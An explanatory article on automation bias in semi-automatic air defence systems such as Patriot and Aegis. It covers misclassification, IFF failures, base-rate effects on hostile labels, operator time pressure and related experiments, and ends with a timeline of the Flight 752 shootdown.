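# Automation bias in semi-automatic air defence: why operators authorise fire on misclassified tracks

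## From radar track to authorised shot

An air defence system detects aircraft and missiles, tracks them and, if necessary, shoots them down before they reach the ships, bases or towns it protects. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. A typical one consists of radars, a command module whose software processes the radar data, launchers, and the missiles or shells they fire. As aircraft and missiles grew faster, crews had less time to react and designers handed more of the work to software. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies each object, ranks the threats and proposes an engagement, but the system fires only if a person authorises it.

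Armed forces keep that person in place partly to catch the software's mistakes. *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, warned that automated systems "are not infallible" and made operators responsible for using sound judgement to prevent friendly fire. This safeguard sometimes fails. U.S. Army crews shot down two coalition aircraft with the Patriot missile system in 2003, and the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. One possible cause is automation bias, which means giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. How much this bias can affect a decision depends on what the software has already settled before a person has to make it.

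### The engagement sequence

The U.S. Army field manual *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2020) lists the steps in order: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. In an invented example, a friendly jet is flying home to an airfield that a missile battery defends, and the jet's transponder, the radio device that should answer the battery's coded challenges, has failed.

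At the detection stage, the battery's radar picks up an echo from an object of possible military interest, which nobody has yet identified. The operator sees at most a new symbol. Patriot's radar covers a sector rather than the full circle, so the crew made its main choice for this stage earlier, when it decided where to point the radar.

Software then joins successive echoes into a track, which is the system's running record of one object's position, speed, height, course and any other sensor data. The operator sees the track as a moving symbol and can look at its figures. These may contain errors, and they do not yet identify whose aircraft it is.

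That view comes from two judgements. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on a radar's emissions). Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The Army manual treats classification as a task within identification. An error in one easily leads to an error in the other, because once the software has classified a track as a cruise missile, there are few friendly reasons for it to be flying towards a friendly airfield. The operator sees the result as a label on the screen. In the invented case, the jet descends fast and straight towards the field without answering the challenge, and the software labels it a hostile cruise missile.

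On Aegis, the U.S. Navy's ship-based system, sailors can still identify a track by hand while the software runs in an autonomous mode, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The software in both Aegis and Patriot applies criteria that people set in advance. A classifier that learned its categories from data might fail in other ways, so applying lessons from these systems to it is an inference.

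The next step is threat evaluation, in which the software estimates what the object is heading for and where and when it will strike, then pairs it with a suitable launcher or missile. If there are several threats, it ranks them by priority. The operator sees the priority and can disagree with it. The software may be correct that the friendly jet is heading for the airfield, since the jet is coming in to land, but it treats the approach as an attack because the track was misclassified.

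The proposal to engage now reaches the operator, who can approve it, decline it, wait for a few more radar updates, ask someone by radio or change the identification. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how that system divides the work. The radar detects and classifies the object. People start from that classification, add outside information and context, judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target, and apply the rules under which they may fire.

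Even after a shot is approved, a Patriot operator can abort the missile in flight. How useful that is depends on the method of fire. In what the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires once, evaluates the result and fires again only if necessary. When there is no time for that evaluation, crews fire a salvo of two missiles almost together. If the target is a friendly aircraft, the salvo removes a pause in which someone might have noticed the mistake.

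### IFF and data links

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An enemy aircraft will not reply correctly, but a friendly one may also fail to if its transponder is dead or the equipment sending the signal is faulty.

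A 1991 U.S. Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned sailors that their IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A missing reply is equally informative however much time the crew has. When time is short, though, the crew can't look for better evidence, and the manual has them presume hostility instead.

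Data links, the digital networks over which aircraft, ships and ground units exchange positions and tracks, offer another way to recognise the jet. They can tell a battery where friendly aircraft are without it having to work that out from its own radar. *JP 3-01* describes a shared picture that normally shows friendly, neutral, unknown and enemy forces. The theatre-wide version is at best close to real time. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre in four seconds, so an old report has to be matched to the right radar track before it is useful. The battery also has to be connected to the network.

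A position report sent by the jet itself would be an independent check on the track's label because it does not come from the same data or rules, unlike a second screen that repeats the battery's own label. The reliability of the equipment that carries the evidence also matters. *Aegis Modernization Program*, the fiscal year 2025 entry on the system by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reported continuing concerns about the hardware reliability and software stability of the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar.

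### Approving a shot and stopping one

Crews can run these systems with more or less automation. Kahn and colleagues compare the options for Patriot and Aegis, which are very similar but have different names.

| Mode | Patriot | Aegis | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator evaluates the track and assigns an identity | The same | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | "Semiautomatic engagement": software identifies and ranks threats, the operator engages | "Auto SM": software identifies threats and notifies the operator, who engages | No shot |
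| Automatic | "Automatic engagement": the system fires at threats that meet set parameters | "Auto-Special": the system does the same | The system fires |

Identification and firing have separate settings. Patriot has an automatic identification mode, and Aegis has an "identification doctrine" that assigns an identity from location, speed, course and IFF. A crew can therefore keep the decision to fire while the software assigns the identity the crew sees when making that decision.

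The important difference, shown in the last column of the table, is what happens when the operator does nothing. Under semi-automatic control there is no shot until a person approves it, whereas under automatic control the shot goes ahead unless a person notices the error and acts before the missile arrives. Distraction under semi-automatic control is therefore more likely to cause a missed threat, meaning a hostile track that nobody engages in time. Under automatic control it lets a shot at a friendly aircraft go ahead.

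Writers disagree about what to call semi-automatic control. Hawley regards semi-automatic Patriot as "in-the-loop" control, in which people make all or most of the decisions, and keeps "on-the-loop" for an operator who supervises and intervenes. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale, based on Noel Sharkey's work, that runs from people deliberating about each target to programs attacking without them. On that scale, a program that selects the target and needs human approval is already on-the-loop because, they argue, the need for approval can become a veto with a time limit at machine speed. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a semi-automatic system still does not fire without its operator. But if an operator approves every proposed shot unless something looks odd, the approval stops no more shots than a veto would.

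Automatic modes exist because some attacks leave operators too little time to decide each shot themselves. Hawley accepts that a large ballistic missile raid could overwhelm operators who tried. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and ambiguous, and Hawley considers classification and identification errors much more likely.

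### Rules of engagement

An operator who believes a track is hostile may still lack permission to fire. Rules of engagement are orders governing when, and on whose authority, a force may open fire. They work alongside weapon control orders, which tighten or loosen that permission, and airspace orders, which set where and when friendly aircraft fly.

Under *JP 3-01*, the decision to engage may stay with the air defence commander for the whole theatre when a region has no active fighting. When hostilities are under way or imminent, the joint commander may delegate it to regional or sector commanders, because there is little time to stop a missile. The U.S. Army calls the line of people who can authorise an engagement the kill chain. Passing a request up this line brings in someone with a wider view but takes some seconds longer.

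A unit acting in self-defence can skip the request. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, though the right may or may not extend to defending others. If the software had labelled the friendly jet an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar, the crew could have fired to protect itself, as one Patriot crew did in 2003. The label therefore influences both how the operator judges the track and whether anyone else checks it before the crew fires.

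### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias concerns the weight an operator gives to a system's output, so an operator can be biased even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a crew knows that in heavy rain its software mistakes helicopters for drones in one case out of five. An operator who treats the label "drone" as certain in such rain shows automation bias, even if the object turns out to be a drone. Conversely, an operator who follows a highly reliable label, with no evidence against it, may hit a friendly aircraft without having shown any bias.

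Kahn and colleagues distinguish two errors that the bias produces. One is the commission error, in which the operator acts on a wrong output of the system. For example, an operator approves a shot at a track labelled "hostile cruise missile" even though the height figure beside the label shows the object climbing steadily away from everything the battery defends. If the object is a friendly jet, the approval is also a wrongful authorisation, which is an operator's approval of fire on a track that is not hostile.

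An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the system did not report it. Aegis, for instance, can remove tracks from the display when they meet preset criteria for clutter such as weather. If a similar filter removed the track of a small, slow drone, an operator might see an empty screen and not search, even after a lookout reported engine noise to the north, and the drone would get through.

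Operators can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an automated system's output when they should have followed it. For example, after a week of false alarms, an operator might dismiss the warning of an incoming missile even though the speed, height and course all agree with it. Hawley describes a similar problem in crews who "under-trust the automation" and do not give it the latitude that a mass attack demands. Simply telling operators to be suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem, because they may authorise fewer wrongful shots but miss more real threats.

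Some shootdowns fit neither pattern. More trust in the display would have helped the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that the Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it as descending.

### The nine-second window

Whether an operator catches a wrong label or authorises fire on it depends partly on how much time they have. This section uses a nine-second window as a worked example, an assumed figure that does not describe any named system.

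The window opens when the proposal appears on the screen and closes at the last moment when a missile could still reach the target soon enough. Soon enough has a definition. The U.S. Army uses the term keep-out range for the horizontal distance from a defended asset at which a successful engagement denies the attacker the effect it wants. Ignoring launch delays, the time left for the decision is

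(distance at the proposal − keep-out range) ÷ closing speed − flight time of the interceptor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a track approaches an airfield at 300 metres per second and the proposal appears when it is 11.7 kilometres away. The keep-out range is 6 kilometres, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. The track covers the remaining 5.7 kilometres in 19 seconds, which leaves the operator nine seconds. If the proposal had appeared 1.5 kilometres later, because a hill hid the aircraft or the software took longer to classify it, the operator would have had four. Reading the label, looking for evidence against it, consulting anyone else and pressing the button all have to fit into that time.

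## How a friendly aircraft gets a hostile label, and what the label is worth

An operator with nine seconds to decide starts from a label the software has already assigned. How far the operator should trust that label depends on how the software can mislabel a track and on how many of the tracks are actually hostile.

### Rules that fit the wrong aircraft

Suppose a preset rule in a system like Patriot or Aegis classifies a track as a hostile cruise missile if it flies faster than 200 metres per second, is descending, points within five degrees of a defended airfield and has not answered an IFF challenge. A friendly jet with a dead transponder meets all four conditions if it is descending towards the airfield to land at 250 metres per second.

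If the designers raised the rule's minimum speed to 300 metres per second, the software would stop mislabelling the jet and would also stop recognising cruise missiles that fly at the jet's speed. A condition about the shape of the approach might work better, because a landing jet slows down and levels out. But the software would have to follow the track for longer before that difference appeared, which would leave the operator less than nine seconds.

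Designers who want to catch every possible threat write broad rules. The criteria used to classify an RAF Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003 were "very broad", according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria included speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and the fact that the aircraft was flying as one of a pair. Extra features help only if missiles and friendly aircraft differ on them and the rule accepts a narrow enough band of values to separate the two.

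In such a case the software has done what its designers specified. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, notes that people usually define a software failure as code that does not meet its performance requirements. A rule that labels a landing jet a missile can meet all of those requirements. Patriot has also had a software failure in the usual sense. In 1991, a timing error made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran, and a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. An engineer can find and patch an error like that, but fixing a broad rule means deciding which threats to risk missing.

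### Missing replies, swapped tracks and lost links

A friendly aircraft may fail to answer an IFF interrogation because its equipment is faulty or because the battery lacks the right codes, and neither side necessarily notices either problem. In the Tornado case, the Ministry of Defence concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, and found that the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes in use.

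The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and judged that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The American services have since developed a replacement, Mode 5, which includes a last challenge before a weapon is released. This challenge can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* (fiscal year 2014) reported that joint tests in 2013 had found deficiencies when Patriot and Aegis sent challenges, and that both needed to improve their use of the last one. The services were already planning software changes, so these results describe an early stage of Mode 5.

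A correct reply identifies the object that sent it only at that moment, so the software must then keep the identity attached to the right track. This is difficult because the radar receives separate echoes, which the software has to link into tracks. It predicts where each track should be at the next update and assigns the echo that fits best. If two aircraft fly closer together than the error in those predictions, it can assign each one's echo to the other's track. A jet that replied correctly half a minute ago may then have a hostile drone's label, while the drone is labelled friendly. The software may also merge the two into a single track with one identity. If it loses the jet for a few seconds and starts a new track, the earlier reply may stay with the old one.

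Better evidence does not remove this difficulty. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), published in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's technical journal, notes that highly informative evidence such as imagery is often sparse or late. That makes it hard to match to one track, especially when tracks have gaps or run close together.

Losing a data link removes position reports that could have contradicted a hostile label, though it does not usually create the label. An area of the screen with no friendly symbols can look the same whether no friendly aircraft is there or no report has arrived. The Defense Science Board found that in Iraq, the links between systems and their ability to match one another's tracks were so limited that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Even a working link may not carry an identification. In the 2013 tests,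 some systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the military data network, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.

IFF and the data link can also fail together. USS Gettysburg's strike group had weeks of IFF failures and Link 16 outages before the 2024 shootdown, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Classifiers that learn from examples

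Developers train a machine-learned classifier on examples instead of writing a list of conditions for it. They collect many samples of sensor data labelled with the correct answer, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of those answers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a radar model that turns each echo into probabilities, one for background clutter and one for each type of target, which add up to one. The system chooses the category with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

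Such models can be better than the methods they replace. Zang and colleagues note that learned detectors have outperformed conventional ones in complex surroundings, where clutter does not follow the statistical pattern that conventional designs assume. A learned classifier might also find a combination of speed, height and echo strength that separates landing jets from missiles more cleanly than any rule an engineer would write. But if it makes a mistake, there may be no single threshold to correct.

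The main weakness appears when conditions differ from those in the training examples, which researchers call distribution shift. The sea may be rougher, or an ally may fly an aircraft type that the developers never included. Because the probabilities must add up to one across the available categories, the unfamiliar aircraft still receives one of those labels unless the developers have added a way to reject objects that fit none of them. Zang and colleagues report that radar detectors tend to be overconfident under distribution shift and may give a wrong category a high probability, so the confidence figure may not reveal the error.

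A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its answers at 90% confidence are correct. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows how a model can lose calibration. The experimenters trained an image classifier to recognise vehicles, using photographs that included no birds or planes. They then showed it 4,000 images, half of which contained birds or planes, and a statistical chart signalled that the model was no longer calibrated.

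The experiments used photographs rather than radar tracks, and the experimenters knew what every image showed. Crews rarely have that knowledge in time. Zang and colleagues explain that confirming the identity of an uncooperative radar target usually takes manual checks, other sources or later analysis. A crew could therefore work with an overconfident classifier for days before anyone found out.

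Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* connects this problem to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and argues that no training set can contain all the variety of a battlefield. The comparison is partly fair, because Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks but its crews encountered many friendly aircraft, and a learned classifier can be just as poorly prepared. But people wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so we cannot infer from its errors how often a learned classifier would fail or how confident it would be when it did.

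Plans to use learned classifiers are not evidence that crews of fielded air defence systems already depend on them to label tracks. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) matched AI methods to the steps of a naval engagement, but only to explore which might be suitable. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal that warns of AI misclassification, mentions TITAN, a U.S. Army vehicle that combines data from many sensors for targeting. TITAN was still a prototype at the time and is not an air defence battery.

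### The value of a hostile label

Whether the label comes from rules or from a learned model, its reliability depends on what share of the tracks are hostile. Suppose that 5% of the tracks a battery sees are hostile, and that the system labels 98% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the others "hostile". Out of 1,000 tracks, 49 hostile ones and 19 others would then get the label, so a hostile label would be right about 72% of the time.

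Counting tracks shows why this is wrong. Out of 1,000 tracks, 50 are hostile, and the system correctly labels 49 of them. The other 950 are not hostile, but the system mislabels 2% of them, which makes 19. The operator sees 68 hostile labels in all, and 49 of those are right, or 72%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(hostile, given the label) = (0.05 × 0.98) ÷ (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.049 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.72.

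More than a quarter of the hostile labels are therefore wrong, although the system makes few mistakes overall. Of the 932 tracks it does not label hostile, only one is hostile.

The result changes sharply with the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are hostile. The table applies the same system error rates to 10,000 tracks.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks labelled "hostile" | Other tracks labelled "hostile" | Chance that a hostile label is right |
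|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 5% | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |

With these error rates, 98% of hostile labels are correct if half the tracks are hostile. If only 1% of tracks are hostile, two out of three hostile labels are wrong.

Real base rates can be lower still. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. A sortie is not the same as a track, so the ratio gives only a rough idea of what any one battery saw. If 4,000 friendly tracks did appear for every hostile one, a system that caught 98% of the threats could mislabel no more than about one friendly track in 10,500 for its hostile labels to be right 72% of the time. An error rate that looks negligible in a test could therefore produce more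 false hostile labels than correct ones.

The base rate can also rise within minutes when an attack begins, and a hostile label may then deserve much more weight than it did before. But friendly aircraft may still be flying during the attack. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reported that three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, while Iran was firing missiles at several Gulf countries, in what U.S. Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident.

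An average error rate can also hide the cases in which the label is least reliable, so it is a poor guide to how far to trust the label on a landing jet. A friendly jet that cruises at high altitude with a working transponder will almost never fit a missile rule, but one that descends towards an airfield without replying often will. Suppose the system mislabels 40% of these descending friendly jets as hostile and correctly labels 98% of hostile tracks. If 5% of the tracks that look like this are hostile, a hostile label on one of them is right only 11% of the time (0.049 ÷ 0.429). The true figure is probably higher, because missiles also descend without replying and so probably make up more than 5% of such tracks.

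A learned classifier that displays "98% hostile" doesn't always make this calculation unnecessary, because its probability already assumes a certain proportion of hostile tracks. If the developers trained and calibrated the model on equal numbers of hostile and other tracks, the 98% applies where half the tracks are hostile. Where only 5% are, the same output means a 72% probability that the track is hostile, assuming that nothing else has changed. If they calibrated it on the traffic that the crew actually faces, the operator can use the 98% as displayed, and correcting it again would count the rarity of hostile tracks twice.

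### Evidence that only repeats the label

An operator who knows that a hostile label is right 72% of the time may look for confirmation from a second source. Suppose that source has the same error rates as the system but makes its mistakes independently. On average, it would also flag 48 of the 49 tracks that the system correctly labelled hostile, but fewer than one of the 19 that the system wrongly labelled hostile. When both sources label a track hostile, they are right about 99% of the time.

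Now suppose the second source is a screen that repeats the battery's label. It shows "hostile" for all 49 correct labels and all 19 wrong ones. The operator still has 68 hostile labels, of which 49 are right, so the chance that a track labelled hostile is hostile remains 72%. The second label adds no information because the screen repeats the battery's label whether or not it is correct.

Many sources fall between these extremes. A neighbouring battery with its own radar but similar rules might repeat half of the 19 errors. Agreement between the two batteries would then be right about 83% of the time, which is an improvement but much less than independent confirmation would give. Ralston's study of how to combine evidence about an aircraft's identity, *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), gives command networks as an example. The identity on the network may come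 from an earlier observation with a similar sensor, so it can share that sensor's errors. NATO planners also recognised the problem and included a chapter on dependencies in the 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, their standard for combining identification data, which a newer edition has since replaced.

A missing IFF reply is especially easy to count twice. In the made-up figures Ralston uses to illustrate his method, 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones give no reply. If the label took no account of IFF, and its errors were unrelated to whether a transponder was working, a missing reply would raise the chance that the track is hostile from 72% to about 85%. But Patriot's rules for recognising hostile missiles in 2003 included the lack of a reply. If a track must lack a reply to get that label, the friendly tracks that get it lack one too, so an operator who reads "hostile missile"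 and then sees "no IFF reply" has no new reason to feel surer.

Learned classifiers can share mistakes that are harder to notice. Zang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same design and training data may make the same errors when new data differs from that training data, so their agreement can make both look more accurate than they are. If many batteries run copies of one model, as *Algorithmic Fratricide* envisages, they may all mislabel the same unfamiliar aircraft.

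An observer on the ground who sees the jet's shape and markings offers a more independent check. The observer may misread them in poor light, but Ralston points out that a dead transponder should not make the observer less accurate.

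## What an operator can check in nine seconds

A report from an observer on the ground, or any other independent check, helps only if it arrives before the operator has to decide.

### What sets the length of the window

In the worked case, the track is 5.7 kilometres outside the keep-out range when the nine-second window opens. At 300 metres per second, it comes 2.7 kilometres closer before the window closes.

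Doubling the track's speed to 600 metres per second would leave the operator no time to decide. The track would cover the 5.7 kilometres in 9.5 seconds, and the interceptor needs ten seconds of flight, so it would arrive too late even if the operator approved the shot instantly. At 250 metres per second, the speed of the landing jet in the earlier example, the operator would have almost 13 seconds. At the original 300 metres per second, an interceptor that needed eight seconds instead of ten would give the operator eleven seconds.

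Detecting and classifying the track faster would also give the operator more time to check it. If the software took three seconds less, the operator would have twelve seconds instead of nine, but the classification would be based on less data.

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, modelled this division of time at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School. They divided the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps of the engagement. Their simulations ranged from a low-stress scenario in which people made the decisions to a high-stress one with fully automated decisions. They listed the timing of human decisions for future work.

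### A time budget

The budget below divides an operator's work into four steps. The times are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Notice the prompt | 1.5 seconds |
| Read the label and flight data | 2 seconds |
| Make an independent check | 5 seconds |
| Decide and act | 1.5 seconds |
| Total | 10 seconds |

The total is one second longer than the window, so the operator finishes the check only if one of the steps goes faster than usual. For instance, an operator already looking at the right part of the screen might notice the prompt in half a second, which would leave just enough time for the other steps.

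The worked case assumes that operators finish the check within nine seconds in 40% of engagements. If the total time follows a normal distribution with an average of ten seconds, this implies a standard deviation of about four seconds. That is a wide spread, with about two thirds of engagements taking between six and fourteen seconds. If crews were more consistent and the standard deviation were two seconds, they would finish in time in only 31% of engagements. With the four-second standard deviation, operators would finish in about 69% of engagements if they had twelve seconds and 16% if they had six.

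In five seconds, a landing jet that slows by one metre per second every second would go from 250 to 245 metres per second, a change an operator could easily miss. An aircraft climbing at 15 metres per second would gain 75 metres in that time, which would be easier to see if the radar measures height accurately enough. Calling someone by radio is riskier because the other person has to find the same track and answer. If no answer comes, the operator has used up the time and learned almost nothing about the aircraft.

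An operator who has not finished the check can either approve the shot based only on the label and flight data or let the window close without firing. A minimum review time, which some have proposed, would not lengthen the window.

### Speed against accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with evidence-accumulation models. In these models, a person collects uncertain evidence over time and decides once the evidence for one answer reaches a set level, called the decision bound. A higher bound makes the person slower but more accurate.

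In a simple version, the operator gets one new observation of a track each second, and each observation has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. The operator keeps a running count, adding one for each observation that suggests a hostile track and subtracting one for each that suggests otherwise. The decision comes when one side leads by a chosen number, k. The chance that it is right is

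0.7ᵏ ÷ (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ).

Each observation moves the count an average of 0.4 towards the right answer (0.7 − 0.3), so we can also calculate the average time.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a right decision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 second |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 seconds |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 seconds |

Raising the lead from one to two takes about two and a half more seconds and removes almost half the errors. Raising it again takes another three seconds and removes fewer errors.

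A deadline can cut this process short. The other steps in the time budget take five of the nine seconds, which leaves four for the check. An operator who wants a lead of three will have it within four observations only 37% of the time. If the operator otherwise goes with whichever side is ahead, and guesses when they are level, about 78% of all decisions would be right, compared with 93% without the deadline. An operator who expects to run out of time might also settle for a smaller lead from the start, and would then make more mistakes even on tracks where better evidence was about to arrive.

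A shorter deadline also gives the label more weight, because the label is on the screen from the start while the operator's own observations arrive one by one. If the operator makes one observation per second and treats the label as equal to one observation, the label makes up half of the evidence after one second and a fifth after four. An operator in a hurry will therefore rely on the label more without trusting it more. That is not necessarily automation bias, since a reliable label may deserve the weight.

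Some people may stop collecting evidence once they see the label. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to distinguish people who treat an aid's output as advice from people whose response it triggers directly. Participants had to spot conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. They were more accurate with the aid than without it when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

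The counting model assumes that every observation brings new information, so it can overstate how much an operator learns by watching longer. If a sensor is faulty or set up wrongly, the operator may see the same error every second, and more time will only make the operator surer of it.

### Experiments on time pressure and reliance

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people follow automation more when they have less time. Rice and colleagues found that they do, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the Rice group's conference paper *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) as evidence of this.

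In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was less reliable.

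People did better under time pressure partly because they stopped rejecting good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that in Rice and Keller's 2009 research, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. An air defence crew that changed its behaviour in the same way would miss fewer correctly labelled threats, but would also authorise fire on more tracks wrongly labelled as threats.

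Researchers often cite a luggage-screening study as counterevidence. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave advice before participants inspected the image, and time pressure worsened performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after they inspected it, and time pressure worsened performance only for those who worked alone. In most cases, participants with an aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

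These results concern performance, and their implications for reliance are not obvious. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as showing less reliance under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, instead emphasise that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both could be true, since someone can follow an aid less often overall and still accept many of its mistakes. The study is therefore weaker evidence against Rice's findings than it is usually taken to be.

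Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that measured something closer to automation bias. Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they detected fewer of the automation's errors.

Salatino's own experiment had military participants decide whether to attack, but it gives less direct evidence about reliance. The team asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators, with either 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Only the type of scenario had a reported effect on the attack rate. Time pressure lowered participants' sense of responsibility from about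 73 to 71 on a scale from −100 to 100, and AI advice lowered it from about 75 to 69. The team suggests that time pressure may have led to overreliance, but participants can feel less responsible without accepting wrong advice, and the published analysis does not separate right from wrong recommendations.

The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues does make that separation. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, they did half the images under a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an expert's initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI.

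One way to measure such reliance is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if the expert adopts it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

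Experiments can disagree partly because some allow graded answers and others allow only two choices. A pathologist can move part of the way towards the AI's number, so an experimenter can detect a small increase in reliance. An air defence operator can only fire or not fire, so the same increase might reverse only a few decisions, and a study that counted only reversals could miss it.

The order of events probably matters too, because people who have already inspected an image can compare the advice with their own judgement, whereas an operator in semi-automatic mode usually sees the label first. The aid's reliability affects whether following it helps, and a harder task makes the same time limit tighter. Nine seconds was the relaxed condition for Rieger and Manzey's luggage screeners, but it could be very short for an operator who has to call another unit. Experiments on aircraft identification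 with limits of 7 and 10 seconds are closer to the operator's task.

Together, the studies provide some evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on advice, especially when they see it before forming their own view. They do not provide a figure that could be applied to the nine-second case.

### Flight 752 and the ten-second claim

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran at 06:12 on 8 January 2020. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that hosted American troops, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack. An operator in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps mistook the Boeing 737 for a hostile target and fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles. All 176 people aboard died.

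The ten-second figure comes from Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Guard's aerospace commander, who said three days after the shootdown that the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superior and had "10 seconds to decide". His account can be compared with two official reports. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021) is the final report of Iran's accident investigation board (AAIB). *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) is from the Government of Canada, which lost 55 citizens on the flight and drew on public sources and classified intelligence.

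| Local time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator probably misidentifies the airliner as a cruise missile | Assessment by the Government of Canada |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target, but the message does not reach the coordination centre | Iranian military account; the Canadian team could not confirm the call |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile | Iranian military account; videos support the launch sequence |
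| 06:14:56 | A sound like a detonation reaches the cockpit microphones | Cockpit voice recorder |
| 06:15:09 | The crew fires a second missile | Iranian military account; videos show the launches about 30 seconds apart |

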